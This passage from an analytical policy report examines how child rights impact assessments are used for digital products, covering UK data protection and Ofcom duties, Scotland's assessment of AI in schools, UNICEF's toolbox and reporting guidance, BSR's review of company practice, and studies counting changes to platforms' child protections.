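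In a CRIA, the company would consult pupils and check whether the tutor helped children with learning disabilities and whether it took time away from rest and play. The company would also compare alternatives, such as giving a hint before a full answer. It could still miss problems that a specialist assessment would catch, such as an unlawful data retention period or a way for strangers to get into the chat. No regulator could fine the company for skipping the CRIA or doing it badly.

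Selling the tutor to schools would complicate the DPIA. The duty to carry it out belongs to the data controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data, and that could be the school. In *A step towards clarity*, Atabey, Hooper and colleagues welcomed ICO guidance that identifies the controller by who actually controls the data rather than by what the provider says. If the school were the controller, it would depend on the company for much of the information needed for the DPIA.

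### One assessment or several?

There is a good practical case for building CRIAs into the data protection and Ofcom assessments that companies already have to do. All three need much of the same evidence, including the ages of the children who use a product, their complaints and the results of safety tests. A start-up that already struggles with overlapping rules is unlikely to welcome another process. The ICO and Ofcom can also demand information and impose fines, which the promoters of a voluntary CRIA cannot do.

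Making an assessment compulsory does not guarantee results, though. At a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing in November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom report on the first nine months of the children's safety duties, which showed no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Nine months is a short time, and the duties involve much more than an assessment, but the finding is a reason not to expect too much from a legal requirement to carry one out.

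The main evidence against combining assessments comes from Wales and Flanders. Payne told Livingstone that children's rights became less visible after Wales made its CRIA part of an assessment based on the whole population's wellbeing and Flanders put its own into a general assessment of regulation. Mukherjee and colleagues, drawing on Payne's work, add that the change in Wales significantly reduced transparency.

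Payne knows the subject well and has advised the Scottish Government and Europe's children's ombudspersons on their CRIA methods. But this is one expert's judgement, not backed by a systematic comparison of assessments before and after the change, and she gave few details about Flanders.

The Welsh problem would probably also take a different form in a company. Welsh officials had to consider children within an assessment of everybody. A DPIA under the Children's Code already concentrates on children, so a company is unlikely to overlook them. It would be more likely to neglect rights that have little connection to data, such as education and play. In Ofcom's assessment, it would be most likely to leave out the product's benefits.

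A company could avoid much of the duplication by gathering its evidence once and using it for all three assessments, while writing and publishing a separate analysis of children's rights. This would fit Payne's advice that organisations adapt a CRIA to their own working practices without losing its focus on the UNCRC. The separate analysis would still be voluntary. Making it compulsory for every digital product that affects children would require new legislation, because data protection law, even on its broadest reading, applies only where a company uses personal data.

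## Who has taken the idea up, and has it changed products?

UNICEF now publishes detailed instructions for companies on carrying out a CRIA, and the Scottish Government has done one on AI in schools. Few technology companies have carried one out. Many have changed their products for children since 2021, but the studies that counted these changes were about the effects of regulation.

### Scotland's guidance on AI in schools

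The clearest official use of the Livingstone team's own work is in Scotland. The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in school education* is a child rights and wellbeing impact assessment, the Scottish version of a CRIA. Officials wrote it to accompany new guidance for teachers, school leaders and local authorities. The non-binding guidance sets out principles, answers common questions, and gives examples of acceptable uses of AI, such as generating practice quizzes.

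The assessment lists the 2025 audit by Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone as one of four pieces of existing research. The other three recorded children's views, including those of 87 children aged 7 to 11 from four Scottish schools. Officials also used discussions with 70 children and young people, and comments that the children's commissioner, the charity Children's Parliament, teaching bodies and trade unions made on a draft. So 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures* exaggerates when it calls the audit "one of only four pieces of evidence".

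Officials cited the audit to show that schools needed guidance on using AI safely. They repeated its statement that companies had largely excluded children's perspectives, which is a stronger claim than the audit's grades support. But they did not name the audit when they listed their changes to the draft. They had added an answer on what to do when a child objects to using AI, mentioned AI's environmental impact, and strengthened the references to Scotland's law incorporating the UNCRC. They had also removed all references to chatbots because of the commissioner's concerns and "emerging evidence" of problems. That evidence may have included the audit, but the officials don't say so.

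Removing the references to chatbots may not have improved the guidance. Most British children use chatbots, so teachers probably need advice about them more than about other AI tools. The revised guidance does say that teachers should have support to understand the emerging risks of AI, but it is addressed to schools and does not oblige any company to change a product.

Officials found that the guidance would have a positive effect on 12 articles of the UNCRC and no negative effects. This finding was almost inevitable, because they were assessing advice to use AI carefully, not the AI tools themselves. They also listed Article 36, on exploitation, under both positive and neutral effects, which suggests that nobody checked the form very closely.

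### UNICEF's toolbox and reporting guidance

UNICEF has done more than anyone to promote CRIAs among companies. Its D-CRIA Toolbox, published in 2025, is for all companies that develop, deploy or use digital technologies, including AI. According to UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment*, the main component is a spreadsheet that assessors fill in step by step and that generates some results automatically. The toolbox also includes advice on consulting children and slides for persuading colleagues that a CRIA is worth doing. UNICEF's *Guidance for Assessors* explains how to turn findings into statements of impact and provides sample recommendations for preventing or reducing harm.

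The toolbox shows that the method has spread, but not that Livingstone was responsible. UNICEF was producing CRIA tools for companies before her team's 2021 report, and it says the toolbox builds on guidance it developed for mobile operators between 2016 and 2021.

To prepare for the toolbox, UNICEF hired BSR, a non-profit business network and consultancy, to review existing tools and company practice. In *Child Rights Impact Assessments in Relation to the Digital Environment*, Erwin-Rose, Darnton and Ogunleye found that none of the tools explained how to assess new technologies such as generative AI, or what to do when two rights conflict. The tools called for companies to consult children but gave little practical advice on how. None contained a full list of children's rights. A tool from Leiden University in the Netherlands covered digital products in general but had no questions about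 differences in children's age, gender or location.

The Dutch government has a CRIA manual on its digital government website, and BSR includes it in its list of tools. The list also includes a separate Dutch tool, from 2022, for government bodies to assess how algorithms affect fundamental rights. Publishing a manual makes it easier for companies to do a CRIA, but it doesn't show that any have done one.

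UNICEF has also tried to get companies to report publicly on children's rights, working with Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested such reporting as one form of pressure in 2021. *Corporate Reporting on Child Rights Impacts in Relation to the Digital Environment* (Rose, Galea Baron and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 195 reports that 95 companies published between 2022 and 2024. Only 17% contained meaningful information on children's rights in the digital environment.

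The guidance asks every company to start with 12 core disclosures and add any others that are relevant. The core disclosures cover who is responsible for children's rights, how the business model affects those rights, how the company handles risks, and what progress it has made. Rose and colleagues recommend choosing figures whose meaning is clear. If a platform reports a rise in the total hate speech it found, there may be more hate speech or the platform may have become better at finding it. The percentage it detects within 24 hours of posting is more informative.

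All of this is voluntary, and a company can omit a disclosure it considers immaterial, preferably with an explanation. But a large shareholder can press a company in ways a charity can't. BSR found that investors increasingly use shareholder resolutions and pressure on boards to get companies to conduct child rights impact assessments.

### What companies do

None of the 52 products in Pothong and Livingstone's 2022 review claimed to comply with the UNCRC, while 27 claimed to comply with data protection law. The review predates the new UNICEF guidance, so these figures are a baseline.

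BSR's later review examined company practice more directly. Erwin-Rose and colleagues interviewed 28 groups, including technology companies, investors, academics and charities, and studied eight CRIAs, four public and four confidential. All the companies they interviewed assessed effects on children in some way, but few used CRIAs. Most relied on their safety teams, who concentrated on problems such as grooming, sexual extortion and harmful content. Some companies maintained that they had no users under 13 because their rules did not allow them.

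Seven of the eight CRIAs were less than about four years old, which suggests the practice is growing from a very small base. Telecommunications companies did more CRIAs than other technology companies and were more willing to publish a summary. Erwin-Rose and colleagues credit UNICEF's tool for mobile operators with much of this. Their interviewees also thought telecommunications companies pose less risk to children than social media companies do, so telecommunications companies have less to fear from publishing.

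Only one of the four public CRIAs was a full report. Only the CRIA for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, involved children directly, through interviews, focus groups and a survey. Others relied on experts or on earlier consultations. Companies told BSR they worried that publishing risks to children, or recommendations they could not carry out, could damage their reputation and expose them to legal liability. This is a serious problem for Livingstone's proposal, which depends heavily on publication.

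Consultants conducted seven of the eight CRIAs and checked the findings of the eighth. This is partly because BSR's sample included four confidential CRIAs that it had carried out itself. BSR sells this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in companies doing more CRIAs. Its finding that few companies do them is therefore more credible than its optimism about growth.

A 2025 article from LSE's media and communications department, *Child rights impact assessment: a policy tool for a rights-respecting digital environment*, reaches similar conclusions. It is based on desk research, interviews with designers and developers, and a review of how technology businesses use CRIAs. It reports many barriers and only partial use of the method. Good practice was most evident among companies responding to data protection law and telecommunications companies responding to advocacy by UNICEF and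 others.

Pothong and Livingstone's interviews with developers help explain why companies do so little without outside pressure. Some developers had their own reasons to take children's rights seriously. A designer at a Danish toy company said that its brand depended on being seen as "the good toy". Two Brazilian makers of educational games received government research funding on condition that their games would be free for publicly funded schools. One of them had a neuropsychologist test a game's effects on 300 children. These cases give some support to attaching conditions to funding, although these developers already wanted to make something for children.

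Clients often made it harder for designers to act in children's interests. The founder of a British design agency said it was asked for repetitive content that would simply keep children watching, and could not afford to refuse the work. A product manager at an Indonesian education company struggled to find time for features that the client's leadership had not prioritized. A CRIA might have identified the problems with such products, but the designers would still have needed the client's permission and money to fix them.

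Regulation gave companies a stronger incentive. The co-founder of a design company working in Israel and the United States said that only a minority of designers read guidelines on children's rights out of personal conviction, and that most did only what they had to. In India, the co-founder of a safety technology start-up saw online safety laws as a business opportunity and built AI products to deal with deepfakes and misinformation. Pothong and Livingstone found their interviewees through professional networks and LinkedIn, so the sample probably overrepresents developers who care about children's rights, and practice across the industry is probably worse.

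But regulation can also displace CRIAs. Several companies told BSR that they had to meet their legal duties before doing anything voluntary, and some had moved staff to compliance work. The EU's Digital Services Act, like the Online Safety Act, requires risk assessments but not CRIAs.

### Changes to products

The best evidence on whether products have changed comes from two studies that Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, carried out for Livingstone's centre. The first, *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), counted the changes to children's privacy and safety that four large technology companies had announced since 2017. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) summarises the second, which covered a wider range of services.

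| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017 to early 2024 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Services | Those of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap | 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots |
| Changes counted | 128 | 108 |
| Most common type at the four large companies | Protection by default | Tools such as parental controls |
| Replies to requests for information | 8 of 50 companies | 5 platforms |

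The totals can't show whether change has sped up or slowed down, because the second study covers a shorter period and many more services. Both studies also depend heavily on what companies chose to announce. An announcement might describe a minor adjustment or a major redesign, and Wood's team heard of some major changes that companies never announced.

In the first study, 63 of the 128 changes protected children by default. In July 2021, for example, Instagram began giving new users under 16 private accounts unless they chose otherwise. The total number of changes peaked at 42 that year, when the Children's Code became enforceable. Wood concludes that regulation was driving the companies to act, and the timing supports him. But he found only five references to legislation in the companies' announcements, all to EU laws. The evidence for a link with the Children's Code is therefore limited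 to the dates and how closely the changes matched its standards. Wood's former employer wrote the code, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

By the second study, the four large companies had moved towards tools that children or parents must find and switch on. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) notes that there is little independently audited evidence on whether these tools work or how many families use them. The companies had already introduced many default settings and may have had fewer left to add, so this shift does not necessarily mean that they became less protective. Smaller social media, gaming and AI services were still adding mainly default protections, especially age checks.

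The spread of age checks shows that counting changes doesn't reveal how well they work. Ayşe Elif Posos Devrani, a communications researcher in Istanbul, compares the two studies in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (2026), an article for the journal *Internet Policy Review*. She reports that 46 of the 70 platforms had at least one method of checking age. She also cites a survey by the British charity Internet Matters in which almost half of children thought the checks were easy to get around, and about a third said they had done so. More than a quarter of parents had let their children get around the checks.

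Evidence on children's experiences is also discouraging. Internet Matters' *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World Year Five Index Report 2026* (2026) found no significant shift in children's experiences of online harm. In *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, the charity 5Rights Foundation acknowledges that children's safety has not yet significantly improved, which contradicts the title. The regulator's figures are more positive. According to the ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025), improvements between April 2024 and October 2025 affected more than three million child users. But that is the number of children whose services changed, and it doesn't show how much they benefited.

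None of this is evidence for or against CRIAs, because Wood classified each change by the risk it addressed and the type of protection it offered, not by how the company decided on it. For example, Instagram could have made teenagers' accounts private because the Children's Code calls for high-privacy settings, without considering a teenager who wants an audience for her music. In a CRIA, the company would have to consider her too. A CRIA may be most useful when it leads a company to abandon a harmful feature before launch, but the counts would not include that decision if the company never announced it.

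The second study recommends mandatory child safety testing before high-risk digital services launch. As Posos Devrani describes the plan, Ofcom would have to approve a company's risk assessment before a high-risk feature reached children. Independent bodies would test and certify products, and the ICO would have to sign off DPIAs for new uses of children's data. Like a CRIA, these checks would come early enough to prevent harm, but they could also stop a launch, which a voluntary CRIA can't do. But a safety test, like Ofcom's assessment, would leave out a product's benefits.

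### Late assessments and evidence of effectiveness

Payne's findings on the British government's CRIAs support the common objection that officials write them late, to justify what they have already decided.

Scotland's assessment of its AI guidance only partly avoided this problem. Officials began work on the guidance in June 2025 but did not contact the government's assessment team until 12 November. That month, the children's commissioner and Children's Parliament commented on a draft. Officials signed off the assessment on 23 January 2026, and Holyrood's *Schools given new guidance of use of AI in the classroom* (2026) reported the new guidance in March. Officials still had time to change the text, and they did, but by then they were unlikely to reconsider whether to encourage AI in classrooms at all.

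It is also hard to know how much the assessment contributed to the changes. Many of them came from comments on the draft, which officials could have requested without doing an assessment. The assessment certainly added a public list of what officials had changed and why, and few companies offer anything similar.

Timing is also a problem for companies. BSR found that they may decide on a CRIA because of bad publicity, pressure from investors or a sharp rise in the number of children using a product. The product is usually on the market by then. Wikimedia published its CRIA in 2023, when Wikipedia was more than 20 years old. A broader human rights assessment had identified risks to children in 2020. Companies that had completed a CRIA told BSR they did not plan to repeat it regularly unless their business or products changed significantly.

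The evidence that CRIAs work is therefore mostly indirect. The Scottish list and Payne's recollections of earlier child impact statements suggest that an assessment can alter the wording of official guidance. BSR's review shows how companies carry out CRIAs, but it doesn't measure what happened to children afterwards. Erwin-Rose and colleagues' findings on 35 broader human rights assessments give some reason for doubt. Twenty mentioned children, but only ten recommended action specifically for them.
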